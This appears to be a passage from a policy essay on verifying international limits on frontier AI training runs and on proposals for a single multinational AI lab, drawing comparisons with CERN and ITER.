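If governments agreed to limit the most powerful training runs, each would want to know whether the others were cheating, and that would be easier to check with a small number of sites. Large training runs need thousands of advanced chips, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Satellites can find these buildings without anyone's permission, and inspectors could visit them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed having the chips record snapshots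 of the weights during training, so that inspectors could later check whether a run had broken the rules.

The concentration of researchers helps inspectors less than the concentration of chips, because an inspector in a San Francisco or Hangzhou office cannot tell what people are working on by watching them type. But limits on chips alone would weaken as methods improved. If methods improved at the pace of 2012 to 2023, then two years after governments set a limit, a lab would need only an eighth of the permitted computing to do what had originally required all of it.

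A lasting agreement might therefore have to cover research on methods, which would be easier to monitor because most of the relevant people work in a few cities. Inspectors could interview them, and an employee who saw a breach would have colleagues who could confirm it. But the experts could scatter once an agreement gave them a reason to, since a researcher can test many ideas with only a laptop and a connection to a modest number of chips.

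Some research could make forbidden training runs harder to detect. If the Oxford-led lab finds a good way to train AI without vast centralised computing, developers might spread a run over many small sites that inspectors would struggle to find. The lab still has a good reason to do the work, because it aims to let Britain compete without an enormous budget.

Inspection also conflicts with secrecy. A lab at RAND's highest security level would keep its own staff out of most compartments and would be unlikely to let a foreign inspector in. Bucknall and colleagues' choice of verification as a shared topic therefore makes sense. Scientists from both sides could look for a way to show an inspector that a training run stayed within the limit without revealing how it worked.

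### One site, one target

Some proposals would allow frontier AI research only at the shared site. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an institution that alone could develop the most advanced AI, while its member states banned such work everywhere else. Checking compliance would be simple, because any large training run elsewhere would break the agreement. The ban would also end the race between labs if countries that stayed out could be persuaded or forced to stop developing such AI.

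The obvious objection is that whoever controlled the site would control the technology. When several labs compete, a government or company that misuses its model faces others with models nearly as good, and customers can leave. A single project would lack this check. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and colleagues (2024) judged that merging the leading Western efforts would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. They were unsure whether it would slow the race or improve security.

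Putting the research on a single campus could make it more or less secure. Governments could afford better security for the campus than any company could. But the campus would also hold every important method, so a spy as well placed as Klaus Fuchs was at Los Alamos could take them all. A multinational staff makes the problem worse. The site would have to either relax RAND's single-country rule for the most sensitive secrets or divide its staff by nationality, and dividing them would defeat much of the purpose of bringing them together.

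CERN has almost nothing to hide because its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Politics still affected it, and it ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. ITER kept Russia as a member, and a Russian-made magnet coil reached the site in 2023. ITER's members depend on one another's parts, which makes it hard to expel anyone. An AI project could deliberately create similar dependence, for instance by having different members hold the chips, the weights and the right to approve a training run. Each member could then stop the others, but the lab would work more slowly.

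A shared AI lab's location would matter as much as its rules. CERN has a treaty with its host that protects it from ordinary interference by Swiss authorities, and an AI lab could have a similar treaty in Geneva or elsewhere. But the lab would probably run on American-designed chips, whose export Washington controls. A European site would protect foreign staff from an order like the one in June 2026, but it would not protect the lab's supply of new hardware.
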